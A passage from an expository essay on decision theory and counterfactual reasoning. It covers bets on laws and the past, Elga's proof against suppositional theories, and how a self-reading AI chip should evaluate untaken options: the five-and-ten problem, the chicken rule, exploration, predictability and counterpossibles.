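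Suppose she is 99 percent confident of L and thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true. The first row then has probability 0.495 and the third has probability 0.01. Endorsing L scores 0.495, and denying it scores 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore deny L, and the same holds at any level of confidence short of certainty.

Schwarz imagines how the agent might explain herself to a colleague who knows the evidence. She would have to say that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way of being right. This explanation is unlikely to satisfy the colleague.

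In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a second betting problem, which concerns the past. A woman who is certain of determinism must either raise her hand, which commits her to Bet 1, or lower it, which commits her to Bet 2. Both are bets on the proposition P that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

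| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

On Lewis's account, the state of the world on that distant Christmas would have been the same whichever bet she took, so P would have been equally true or false. Let q be her probability for P. Then:

- Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1.
- Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

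Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whatever q is, so causal decision theory recommends it. But the woman knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so she is certain to lose $1 on Bet 1 and win $1 on Bet 2. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends Bet 2, and Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

We can make the same offer to the chip without mentioning prehistory. Let P be the proposition that its wiring and the contents of its memory this morning lead it to take Bet 2. If the chip reasons in Lewis's way, it takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar.

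Dorr's account gives the right advice about both bets. If the scientist had done otherwise, L would still have been true, and if the woman had raised her hand, the distant past would have made P false. But Gallow describes another bet where it fails. An agent is certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c, and chooses between these:

| | Initial conditions were c | They were not c |
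|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She ought to take bet a, which she is certain will pay $10. On Dorr's account, though, the initial conditions would have been different if she had chosen differently. If she takes bet a, she gets $10, but she would have got $11 from bet b. If she takes bet b, she gets $1, but she would have got nothing from bet a. So bet b seems better whichever she takes. The same table is also a problem for Lewis if we replace "initial conditions were c" with "no law ever fails".

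Dorr suggests that anyone who cares about such bets has very strange values, so we shouldn't rely much on our intuitions about what she ought to do. This is reasonable for bets on the big bang, but less convincing for the chip's bet on this morning's memory, where the only strange thing is that somebody can read the memory.

### Why no single way of supposing an act will do

Elga (2022) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a large family, which he calls *suppositional*, has a rule for imagining an act that handles all these cases. Such a theory scores an act by the expected value of the outcome on the supposition that the agent does it. The family includes evidential decision theory and the usual causal theories. The proof covers any method that yields a set of probabilities in which the act is certain.

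Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks is more likely than not to be true. Let H be the proposition that the world at the first moment of 1900 was in a state that, under D, leads to her raising her hand today. She faces two problems.

- In the *bet on the laws*, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. A true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, she gets a large sum M if H is true, and a small extra sum T if she keeps her hand down.

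In the second problem, H corresponds to the million dollars in the opaque box. H was settled in 1900, and whether or not it is true, she does better by T if she keeps her hand down. A causal theorist who takes both boxes should therefore keep her hand down in this problem, though she should raise it in the first.

The supposition of each act distributes probability over four possibilities:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
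|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark combinations that can't occur. If H and D are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true without H, she doesn't.

To recommend endorsing D in the first problem, a theory needs a > d + f, which implies that a is greater than d. In the second problem, it must favour keeping her hand down for every positive M and T:

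M(a + b) < Md + T

This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't exceed d. But then a can't exceed d either, which contradicts the first result. No choice of the six numbers gives the right answer to both problems.

Elga also shows directly that the agent can't hold both the past and the laws fixed. If supposing either act leaves the probability of H unchanged, then a + b = d. If it leaves the probability of D unchanged, then a = e. The second row must add up to 1, so (a + b) + a + f = 1, and a is at most 1/2. But a is now her probability for D, which is more than 1/2.

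The do-rule seems to escape this proof. It deletes whatever normally produces the choice, so it can assign a nonzero probability to H and D being true while her hand stays down. Elga assigns this zero probability because no possible world fits that description. An agent that uses the do-rule therefore avoids the contradiction by reasoning about contradictory situations. Schwarz asks how the agent should assign a value to such a situation, since contradictory things would be true if the past, the laws and the new choice were all as described.

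### Keeping both fixed anyway

Some philosophers reply that these problems are not real decisions. Elga discusses a version from James Joyce, who argues that no suitable division of the world into states represents the bet on the past. This reply might save causal decision theory from refutation, but it would not help the designer, because somebody could still offer her chip the bet.

Williamson and Sandgren think the problem lies with counterfactuals that make the laws "modally fragile", meaning that the laws would fail if anyone did anything different. They propose dividing the possibilities into just L and not-L. The score for endorsing L then equals the agent's probability for L, and the score for denying it equals her probability for not-L, which is the obvious answer. They offer two ways to justify this division.

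The first uses *impossible worlds*, which are sets of claims that could not all be true together. The nearest world where the scientist denies L may then have our past and our laws, even though these imply that she endorses it. To keep the impossibility from implying everything, Williamson and Sandgren require it to stay local, so that apart from one impossible event at the point of divergence, the world is as much like a possible one as it can be. For the chip, this means a world with r1, the actual laws, a choice of $5 and a payout of $5. This verdict is sensible, but it requires a theory of conditionals in which an impossible world can be nearer than a possible one.

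The second way is to reword the bet. If the scientist is betting on whether L holds in *the actual world*, and "actual" always refers to our world, then what happens in other worlds can't affect whether she wins. This avoids impossible worlds, but it fails in cases worded specifically to exclude this reading, and Williamson and Sandgren need a further rule for those. Rewording also doesn't help the chip, which has to work out the effects of its choice, not whether a proposition is true.

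Gallow keeps claims 1, 2 and 3 and rejects claim 4. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. Let B be 1 if the agent bets that a law fails, M be 1 if a law does fail, and W be 1 if she wins. The model contains the equation:

```
W := B × M
```

The actual value of M is 0. If we set B to 1 and leave M alone, W is 0, so she would have lost. A similar model shows that she would have lost a bet against the actual initial conditions. But no single model can include the choice, the laws and the initial conditions, because Gallow requires every combination of values to be possible, and one of these combinations is impossible. The laws would have been the same, and so would the past, but we can't infer that both would have been the same together.

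Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections to this theory. Suppose someone offers a confident agent a deal that pays $1 if no law fails and costs her $1 otherwise, and then another deal with the same stakes on the initial conditions. According to the theory, she should accept each deal. But the theory can't model a single bet on the two facts together, so it gives her no advice about that bet.

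Schwarz also suspects that the ban on impossible combinations is easy to get round. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1, and a variable records only whether the laws have this general form. The form of the laws, the initial conditions and the choice can then vary independently, because the constant can take whichever value makes the combination possible. Schwarz gives such a case, in which someone declines to bet that a well-established historical event never happened. The model implies that if she had taken the bet, the event would not have happened.

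Another objection concerns a coin that lands heads after somebody declines to bet on heads. The simplest model implies that she would have won if she had bet. But suppose her bet would have made the flipper use his other hand, resulting in a different flip. Gallow replied that, in that case, a larger model that includes the hands shows the simple one is incorrect. This seems fair, but it means the chip can't trust a small model of its choice unless it knows something about the larger ones.

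### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Another approach keeps the troublesome counterfactuals but gives them no weight. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) imagine Simone, who is 99 percent confident of a proposition about the past. A bet on it wins her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that the proposition, if true, determines that she won't bet. Standard causal decision theory values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to count the car, since she could win it only if a law failed. Their *selective* causal decision theory drops that outcome and adjusts the remaining probabilities. The bet is then worth −$10, so Simone should refuse it.

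Kment defends a related rule, that when we evaluate an option, we should assume it is compatible with all the facts our decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. In the bet on the past, this assumption makes Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1. Under this rule, an agent who is certain that such facts determine her action should in effect follow evidential decision theory. If she is certain that they don't, she should follow causal decision theory, and if she is unsure, she should use a weighted average of the two.

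Kment's rule therefore gives up the general argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two people might face the same boxes with the same confidence in the predictor, and one should take a single box and the other both, because only the first is certain of determinism. The rule can also recommend betting against a law that the agent believes. In one of Kment's examples, the probabilities are:

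- 0.6 that L is true and determines that she will deny it
- 0.1 that L is true and determines that she will assert it
- 0.3 that L is false and the laws leave her choice open

Her total probability for L is 0.7. Asserting L is compatible only with the last two possibilities, and given those, the probability that L is true is 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4. Denying L is compatible only with the first and the last, and given those, the probability that L is false is 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3. So she should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

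Both rules are designed for agents who don't know what they will do, but the chip may know. If it has worked out that r1 leads to p1, then every way of picking $5 requires a law to fail. Sandgren and Williamson's theory permits an act only if at least one of its outcomes is worth taking seriously, and no outcome of picking $5 is. Kment's rule requires the chip to condition on something it gives a probability of zero, which produces 0/0 again. Both rules therefore fail the first test. Sandgren and Williamson's theory also prevents the chip from correcting the error, because a chip that knew it was on course for the $5 would have to rule out the $10.

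### Letting the answer depend on the prize or the context

Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both decision problems. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, challenges this assumption by treating the laws as a predictor, like Death in a well-known story. Death has written in his appointment book whether he will look for you in Damascus or Aleppo, and he nearly always predicts correctly. The surer you become that you will go to Aleppo, the surer you should be that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. So your probabilities shift as you deliberate.

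Elga's two problems offer different prizes, so an agent's expectations about her own act might shift differently in each. Her probabilities for what the laws predict would then differ too, and the numbers in the two halves of the proof need not match. The drawback is that what an agent stands to win can affect what she believes. Fusco considers this a modest exception to the usual view that beliefs don't depend on values. This response is available only to an agent whose expectations about her act can still change, which excludes a chip that has proved what it will do.

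McNamara keeps the idea that agents should consider what their acts would bring about, but points out that the meaning of "would" depends on context, as it did for Fred's two onlookers. On his version of causal decision theory, the right standard of nearness varies between conversations and decisions. Elga had briefly suggested relaxing the assumption of a single rule for supposing an act, and McNamara shows how to do this and handle both of Ahmed's bets.

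This fits the way people talk, and people usually pick up the relevant context without effort. A designer, however, would have to give the chip a procedure for determining which context it is in before it could evaluate what would happen if it picked $5.

### When the nearest alternative is a broken chip

Lewis's and Dorr's accounts apply to the ordinary choice between banknotes as well as to bets on the laws of nature, which few machines will ever make. Both let the chip evaluate taking the $5 even if it is certain to pick the $10, so they pass the first test. Whether the evaluation is sensible depends on what has to change inside the chip.

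On Lewis's account, some transistor disobeys the laws shortly before the choice, the circuit enters p3 or p4, and the chip gets $5. The account also seems to settle which state to imagine, a question that do(A = 5) left open, because the state that takes the smaller miracle is nearer. But the size of the miracle may be a bad reason for choosing a state. In the version with the overheating circuit, picking $5 by way of p3 is better than picking $10, but doing so by way of p4 loses money. If p4 differs from p1 by one transistor and p3 differs by two, the chip will conclude that picking $5 would lose money, and a slightly different circuit layout would reverse its decision.

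The timing of the miracle matters too. If the transistor flips at the last moment, the program will already have chosen $10 and perhaps recorded that in its log, and only the machinery that presses the button will go wrong. The chip would then infer that if it picked $5, its log would be false. Schwarz uses a parallel example from Jonathan Bennett, in which a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If no cars had been on the road, nobody would have died, and there would have been no inquiry into why the cars had mysteriously disappeared. To get this right, we have to imagine a *ramp*, a short stretch of earlier history in which the drivers stay away. The chip also needs a ramp, one that leads through its deliberation to the $5. But its deliberation reliably leads to the $10, so something in the ramp has to go wrong.

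In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the cosmic-ray case, an agent always takes the left path because it expects to go right only if a ray damages its circuits, and it would then be insane. They add that something has gone wrong if this reasoning is the only reason the agent always goes left. The case is usually treated as a warning about uncertain hardware, but it is also a problem for theories that look for the smallest departure from the actual world.

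Dorr's account seems especially vulnerable. A well-made chip corrects small electrical fluctuations, so if we rearrange a few particles without changing anything large enough to notice, the chip will nearly always make the same choice. Lawful histories where it chooses differently will usually involve a well-timed cosmic ray or a failed component. If the chip would take the $10 only after radiation damage, taking the $10 again scores −$40. Albert and Loewer's probabilities would presumably give the same score, since nearly all the arrangements of particles that lead to the chip taking the $10 would include the damage.

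Lewis does better here, because a miracle needs no cause. A transistor can flip without any ray to flip it, and the chip can get its $10 undamaged. But after the miracle the laws apply again, so any lasting fault will last. Suppose that the smallest miracle that makes the chip press the $5 button is one that leaves a transistor stuck, and that a stuck transistor makes it press the same button every day. The chip will face the same choice for 100 more days, and today only, the $5 comes with a bonus of $100. There are three totals to compare:

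- Pressing $10 every day brings in 101 × $10 = $1,010.
- Pressing $5 today and $10 afterwards brings in $105 + 100 × $10 = $1,105.
- Pressing $5 today with a transistor that stays stuck brings in $105 + 100 × $5 = $605.

The chip ought to compare the first two figures and press $5. But if it is on course to press $10, Lewis's account gives it the first and third figures, and it still presses $10.

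This also fails the fourth test. The $5 gets a low score because only a fault would make the chip press it, and that is true because the score is low. If the chip were already on course to press $5, it would need no fault, and it would correctly expect $1,105. Agent A's reasoning had a similar loop, but this chip's false verdict comes from a stuck transistor, not from a peculiarity of the logical arrow.

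On the third test, the chip could carry out part of Lewis's procedure by itself. It could simulate its own circuit, flip as few transistors as possible, and see what followed, without anyone having to mark where the agent stops and the rest of the world begins. But the smallest departure might be in the light from the banknotes rather than in the agent, so that the chip mistook one note for the other. The procedure would then show only what would happen if the chip misread the choice. To exclude such cases and the stuck transistors, the chip would need a way to tell which departures amount to deciding differently.

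Lewis could leave this vague in the case of Nixon, because one extra firing of a neuron does not damage a person. Nixon might also have pressed the button for any number of ordinary reasons. But a program that chooses an option only because its sum is larger has no ordinary way of choosing the option with the smaller sum.

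## Freedom as not knowing what one will choose

Lewis and Dorr both tried to describe a world in which a chip on course to pick the $10 picks the $5 instead. Some philosophers think the problem comes from assuming that the chip already knows which banknote it will pick. They hold that an agent can't treat its own choice as settled while it is still deliberating, and that its options are open in this sense. If they are right, the designer may never have to say what would happen if an agent did something it knows it will not do, because no agent has that knowledge while deliberating.

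### Predictions that defeat themselves

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. Determinism allows this. The box needs only a very simple program, and anyone who knows which prediction the box is given can work out which light will come on. But Laplace's all-knowing intelligence can't predict the light correctly if it has to reveal its prediction to the box first.

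We can wire the chip in the same way. Let r(x) be what the chip does when someone tells it that it will do x. The announcement x comes true only if r(x) = x. With two banknotes, there are four patterns of response:

| Pattern | Told "$10" | Told "$5" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks $10 | $10 | $10 | "$10" |
| Always picks $5 | $5 | $5 | "$5" |
| Does as told | $10 | $5 | Both |
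| Does the opposite | $5 | $10 | Neither |

Demski and Garrabrant consider what happens if a reliable predictor can tell an agent its prediction. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor must either make mistakes or keep quiet. If the agent always does what was predicted, the predictor can get it to take either banknote by predicting that it will. But the agent's program determines how it responds to predictions, so a good program could make the arrangement benefit the agent.

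An agent can even defy a prediction that nobody announces. Suppose that a program H is meant to predict any chip's choice from its code. An engineer builds a chip, D, that runs a copy of H on D's own code and then picks whichever banknote, $5 or $10, H didn't predict. H is therefore wrong about D. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) draws the comparison with Turing's result to support the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in its choices.

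Michael Scriven discussed a device like D in 1965, and his readers argued about whether a faster predictor could finish before the device did. Speed doesn't matter in Ismael's version, where the box receives the prediction directly. To predict the light, the intelligence has to know the box's input, which is its own prediction. It must therefore predict what it will predict, revise its prediction accordingly, and so on without end, however much it knows about the past.

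In *The Open Universe*, Ismael applies this to people. In her example, a woman decides on the cautious option, her partner says this was always going to happen, and she angrily does the opposite. Any prediction that reaches her before she acts becomes another input to her decision, and she may respond by doing something else. Ismael denies that the openness of the choice is mere ignorance. She compares someone who tries to predict her own choice to a swimmer who pushes a floating object away by reaching for it.

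Ismael also denies that anything inside the world could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. A list of past events, together with the laws, fixes what happens next only if the list is complete. Nothing in the world can check that its list is complete, because an influence missing from the list may still arrive in time to make a difference. This is a good point about the universe, but it does little to stop a well-shielded chip from predicting its own choice, since the chip needs only its code, its inputs and the assumption that nothing will disturb its hardware.

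Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks we can learn nothing about determinism from such devices. On this view, they show only the obvious point that nobody can correctly predict an event while acting to disprove their own prediction. This seems a little harsh, because Ismael agrees that the devices are consistent with determinism and uses them to explain why the future seems open. But Syrakos's objection does show how much depends on the agent's acting to disprove the prediction.

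### Answers that cannot be wrong

Ismael also compares deciding to answering a question that has no wrong answer. If someone asks a computer what word is about to appear on its screen, any word it displays will be correct, so it can choose the word for its effects. Ismael thinks "What will I decide?" is the same kind of question for the person deciding. Evidence about the person's character or past no longer helps them answer it, because their decision *screens off* that evidence, which means that once they have decided, the evidence adds nothing to what they know about the decision. They also can't just wait to find out, because if they only wait, they may never decide.

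David Velleman called this *epistemic freedom* in 1989. An agent has it when she could affirm any of several incompatible statements and be right, because affirming it would make it true. Velleman suspected that people confuse this freedom with freedom from causes. James Joyce develops the idea to explain how an agent can have beliefs about her own upcoming acts. He argues that she can't reach a deliberate decision without forming such beliefs, since they are part of what causes her to act. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, but they don't justify the act.

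The chip that does what it tells itself it will do has epistemic freedom. Whether it tells itself "$10" or "$5", it will be right, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. Ismael says the agent then chooses according to which effects it prefers. As a first approximation, it treats its decision as a free variable and works out what to expect given each value.

That requires the agent to know how likely each outcome is given each decision. Ismael assumes that the agent's beliefs already reflect how the laws connect its decisions to other events. This assumption is reasonable when explaining why the future seems open, but the designer has to write those connections into the chip. The account gives the designer a reason to treat both banknotes as live options, but it doesn't supply the scores.

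### Whether a deliberator can have probabilities for its options

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn took a stronger view, that a deliberating agent should assign no probability at all to its options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for this with bets. Suppose someone offers the chip a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the chip picks $10. It then has four options:

| | Refuse the ticket | Buy the ticket |
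|---|---|---|
| Pick $10 | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| Pick $5 | $5.00 | $4.10 |

Buying the ticket and picking $10 is the best option at any ticket price below $1. If the chip's probability for an event is the highest fair price it would pay for such a ticket, then its probability for picking $10 is 1. Levi takes this to mean that the chip is certain it will pick $10. He also holds that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. Picking $5 is not a serious possibility for a chip that is certain it will pick $10, so it is not an option. The same argument eliminates every inferior option from every choice, which leaves principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi would rather give up the agent's probabilities for its own choices than accept this result.

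In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to an earlier version of this argument. He argued that the most an agent would pay for the ticket *together with* picking the $10 doesn't measure how likely the agent thinks it is to pick the $10. An agent that had doubts about what it would do after buying the ticket might well refuse to buy it. Levi answers that an agent with such doubts doesn't control its choice, and so is not deliberating about it.

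Spohn thought that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under their own control. Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A diner still choosing her wine can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and less likely still to order a shot of petrol. Someone choosing between two jobs would naturally think herself more likely to accept one of them if that employer added $10,000 to the salary.

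Hájek also imagines someone who has good evidence about what an agent will choose and then discovers that she is that agent. It would be odd if her probabilities for the choice vanished at that moment. Other probabilities would have to vanish too. Suppose a man is deciding whether to holiday in Italy or Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying. Hájek isn't persuaded by appeals to free will, since we regard other people as free and still assign probabilities to what they will do.

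Vavova replies that Hájek defeats the arguments he considers but misses the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. Liu and Price defend Levi's conclusion by arguing that a deliberating agent's view of her own mind is "transparent". She finds out whether she believes it is raining by thinking about the weather, and she finds out what she will do by thinking about what to do. They also argue that Joyce, who opposes Levi, holds a principle that amounts to much the same thing.

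Levi's proposal wouldn't help a designer who uses ordinary conditional probability. If P(takes $5) is undefined, so is any fraction with it as the denominator, and an undefined score is no better than 0/0. Hájek has long argued against defining conditional probability as a fraction. He points out that the probability of an event given itself should be 1, even if the event has no probability of its own. A designer could follow him, treat conditional probabilities as basic, and enter "if the chip takes the $5, it gets $5, with probability 1" directly. The chip could then score an option it was certain not to take, which passes the first test. But the score would be correct only because the designer already knew it, as with the equation G := C.

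### Starting from agency instead of physics

Jessica Taylor begins with an agent that observes and acts, whereas most of the philosophers discussed so far begin with physics and look for room in it for choice. Taylor explains other claims by what such an agent could do to refute them. "I will pick $10" can't be a law for this agent, because the agent could refute it by picking $5. "I will do whatever program f outputs" can't be a law either if the agent can run f and then do something different. But the agent can test "if I pick $10, I will see $10" by picking $10. The law of gravity becomes a set of claims that the agent could test by dropping objects from different heights.

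The agent can also test the hypothesis that it runs on a certain computer. The hypothesis is false if the agent and the computer would act differently under some policy. Taylor argues that the agent cannot always refute the hypothesis by simulating the computer and doing the opposite, because by the time it has simulated the first t steps, step t is already over. This argument works for step-by-step simulation, but a proof about what a program will do can be much shorter than a run of the program, and agent A's problems came from proofs.

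Taylor's approach also assumes that the agent has several actions available and could adopt any of several policies. That may be a good starting point for a philosophy of physics, but the designer can't use it as a definition. If the chip never picks $5, nobody tests "if I pick $5, I will see $5". The claim that a test *would* have refuted this statement if it were false is itself an action counterfactual.

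### Playing chicken with the universe

A programmer can build the contrary response into an agent. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed the rule that if an agent can prove that it will not take an action, it should take that action immediately. Slepnev put this rule into a program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and called the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

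```
A():
    for each action a:
        if the system proves "A() ≠ a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a value n for which the system proves "A() = a → U() = n"
    return the action with the highest n
```

A has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence has a proof, so its search needs no limit. If A finds no value for some action, it gives up. To see how the first loop blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, suppose the proof exists.

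1. The system proves the spurious sentence "if A takes the $10, it gets 0".
2. From the code of U alone, the system also proves "if A takes the $10, it gets 10".
3. A can't get both amounts, so the system proves that A does not take the $10.
4. The first loop finds this proof, and A takes the $10.
5. The system has therefore proved something false.

If the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen, so it doesn't prove the spurious sentence. The same reasoning rules out every wrong value for either banknote. A finds a value of 5 for the $5 note and 10 for the $10 note, and takes the $10.

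In the original problem, the argument from Löb's theorem worked because finding the spurious proof would have made the proved sentence true. Here, finding it would make the sentence false, so the argument fails. If the system is sound, the first loop never makes A do anything. It is enough that A would act if the loop found a proof. But the system can't prove its own soundness, so A can't work out in advance that the loop will find none.

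This agent does better on the third test than the earlier proposals because nobody has to tell it where in the universe's code it appears. If a programmer scrambles U, A can still choose well as long as the system can prove that the scrambled program is equivalent to the simple one.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that agents of a closely related type need something like the rule. Such an agent has no first loop. For each action, it goes through the possible payouts in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If the system proves that the agent will not take an action, then *every* payout for that action is provable, so the agent records whichever comes first. If the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5.

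If both lists instead start with the highest possible payout, the agent records that payout for any action it provably will not take. It would then take such an action, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves that the agent will not take an action, and the agent records the true payouts. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, starting with the highest payout is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the actual payouts are.

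Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. And the rule is hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, "take any action that has probability zero", may only raise that action's probability from zero to an infinitely small number.

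Real chips have no halting oracle, so both loops would need a search limit. The first loop's limit would have to be higher, because the proof in step 3 combines two other proofs. Some critics add that an agent might prove a fact that merely accompanies its choice, such as that it will picture the number 5 just before choosing. If picturing a 5 rules out taking the $10, an agent with an oracle will also find the proof that it does not take the $10, and the rule will apply. A limited search might miss that proof.

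A more serious objection involves a payout that depends on what is provable. Suppose the $10 button pays $10 unless it is provable that the agent will not press it, in which case it pays nothing. A machine that always presses the button gets $10. But a proof-searching agent that uses Peano arithmetic takes the $5. It can prove that it would press the $10 button only despite a proof that it won't, in which case the button would pay nothing. In fact there is no such proof, so the button would have paid $10. An agent with a stronger proof system gets this case right, but someone can write a similar payout rule for that system.

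Here the agent's low opinion of the $10 is false, and it persists because the agent never presses the button. So the rule passes the second and fourth tests for ordinary banknotes but fails both in this case. It passes the first test in a peculiar way, by ensuring that the agent never proves what it will not do. But the agent still has to interpret the idea of taking the other action, and it can interpret pressing the $10 button only as an act of defiance, much as the cosmic-ray agent could interpret its better option only as a malfunction.

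### Trying every action now and then

A designer can also make an agent act at random a small fraction of the time, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. Suppose the chip picks a banknote at random in one round out of every hundred. Over 10,000 rounds, it will pick the $5 by chance about 50 times and receive $5 each time. Every action has a positive probability, so there is no division by zero, and the chip bases its scores on the payoffs it has recorded.

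Random exploration also corrects some mistakes that would otherwise last forever. For example, the chip whose faulty equation gave $0 as the payoff for taking the $10 would eventually take it and could then correct the equation. Random exploration passes the fourth test more convincingly than intervening on the choice did, because without it the chip could not discover the designer's mistakes.

The positive probability is not enough by itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent is 95 percent sure it is in the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95 percent. The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could conclude that the $10 pays well on exploratory rounds and nothing on ordinary ones, and exploration would never prove it wrong. To keep the agent uncertain, they suggest a probabilistic variant of playing chicken,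 in which the agent does something else if it is too sure of what it will do.

But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores in this way applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code, or is an excellent judge of character, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing it. But a candidate who steals as a policy will look untrustworthy from the start.

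Suppose the job pays $1,000 and the goods are worth $200. The agent gets $1,200 on the rare occasions when it steals at random and $1,000 when it is honest, so it concludes that stealing is worth an extra $200. But if it makes stealing its policy, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it, so it gets nothing. After that, the interviewer turns the agent away even on days when it has randomly chosen honesty, so further exploration won't teach it what a reliable guard earns.

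The agent has accurate records of what happens when it steals and nobody could have expected it, but it needed to know what would happen if it were the sort of agent that steals. So exploration passes the second test when the payout depends only on the act, as it does with the banknotes, and fails it when someone else responds to the agent's policy. It doesn't fully pass the third test either, because the designer has to supply the list of actions and a source of randomness that the agent can't predict.

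### A chip with no wish to defy anyone

An ordinary chip that compares the banknotes always picks $10, whatever anyone tells it. If an engineer announces that it will pick $10, she is right, and the chip can reach the same prediction by reading its own code. Nothing in Ismael's argument prevents this. She notes that a sophisticated agent need not defy every prediction to be unpredictable, as long as it sometimes might, but this chip has no instruction that responds to predictions at all. One could say that it would defy the prediction if it wanted to, but this is Moore's conditional again, and the chip has no desire to defy the prediction.

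An agent might also fail to know its choice because the calculation is too hard. The physicist Seth Lloyd argued that no general method can tell an agent what it will decide, or even whether it will reach a decision, and that the only sure way to find out is to deliberate. Ismael thinks this is irrelevant, since a quicker method would only give the agent another prediction to defy. But if an agent has no wish to defy predictions, then of the two obstacles, only the difficulty Lloyd describes could keep it from knowing its choice. This chip doesn't face that difficulty. Turing proved that no method works for every program, but it is easy to see what a program that compares 5 with 10 will do.

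The designer can still make the chip uncertain about what it will choose by adding the chicken rule or a source of randomness. Either may be worth having, but the program did not need that uncertainty to choose well. People don't seem to need it either. Someone who is certain that she will take the $10 still knows that taking the $5 would leave her with $5.

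## Alternatives that are logically impossible, and agents with copies

A chip that reads its own code has a special difficulty when it considers taking the $5. Let F be its program and x its input today. It follows from the code that F returns $10 on x, just as it follows from arithmetic that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. Supposing that F returns $5 on x therefore means supposing that a mathematical truth is false.

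Lewis's small miracles break only laws of nature. Those laws could have been different, so there are possible worlds in which a neuron fires unprompted and Nixon presses his button. There are also possible worlds in which the chip picks $5 because a transistor has failed or the factory installed another program. But there is no possible world in which a working circuit runs F on x and returns $5. This logical impossibility is probably the deepest difference between the designer's puzzle and the philosophers'.

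A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible. Philosophers also call it a *counterlogical* when the clause is logically impossible. On the standard account, every counterpossible is vacuously true, because its "if" clause holds in no possible world. "If F returned $5 on x, the chip would get $5" is therefore true, but so is "if F returned $5 on x, the chip would get a million dollars", and so is the same sentence with any other payoff.

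### Whether any counterpossible is false

Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) accepts that all counterpossibles are true. He thinks some seem false because we rely on a rule of thumb: once we accept "if A, then C", we reject "if A, then not C". The rule works well when A is possible but misleads us when it isn't.

Mathematical practice gives this view some support. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points to proofs by contradiction. A mathematician might say that if there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add one, and the result would be a larger prime. Mathematicians accept such a conditional whenever its "then" clause follows from its "if" clause, even if the "then" clause is absurd. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so Schwarz concludes that, if counterpossibles work this way, the chip would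 get $5, a million dollars and a round square if F returned $5.

Others think that some counterpossibles are plainly false. In 1997 Daniel Nolan gave the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. If Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. This seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false. Francesco Berto and colleagues defended the same view against Williamson in 2018. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P were equal to NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That seems right, and it would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP are different.

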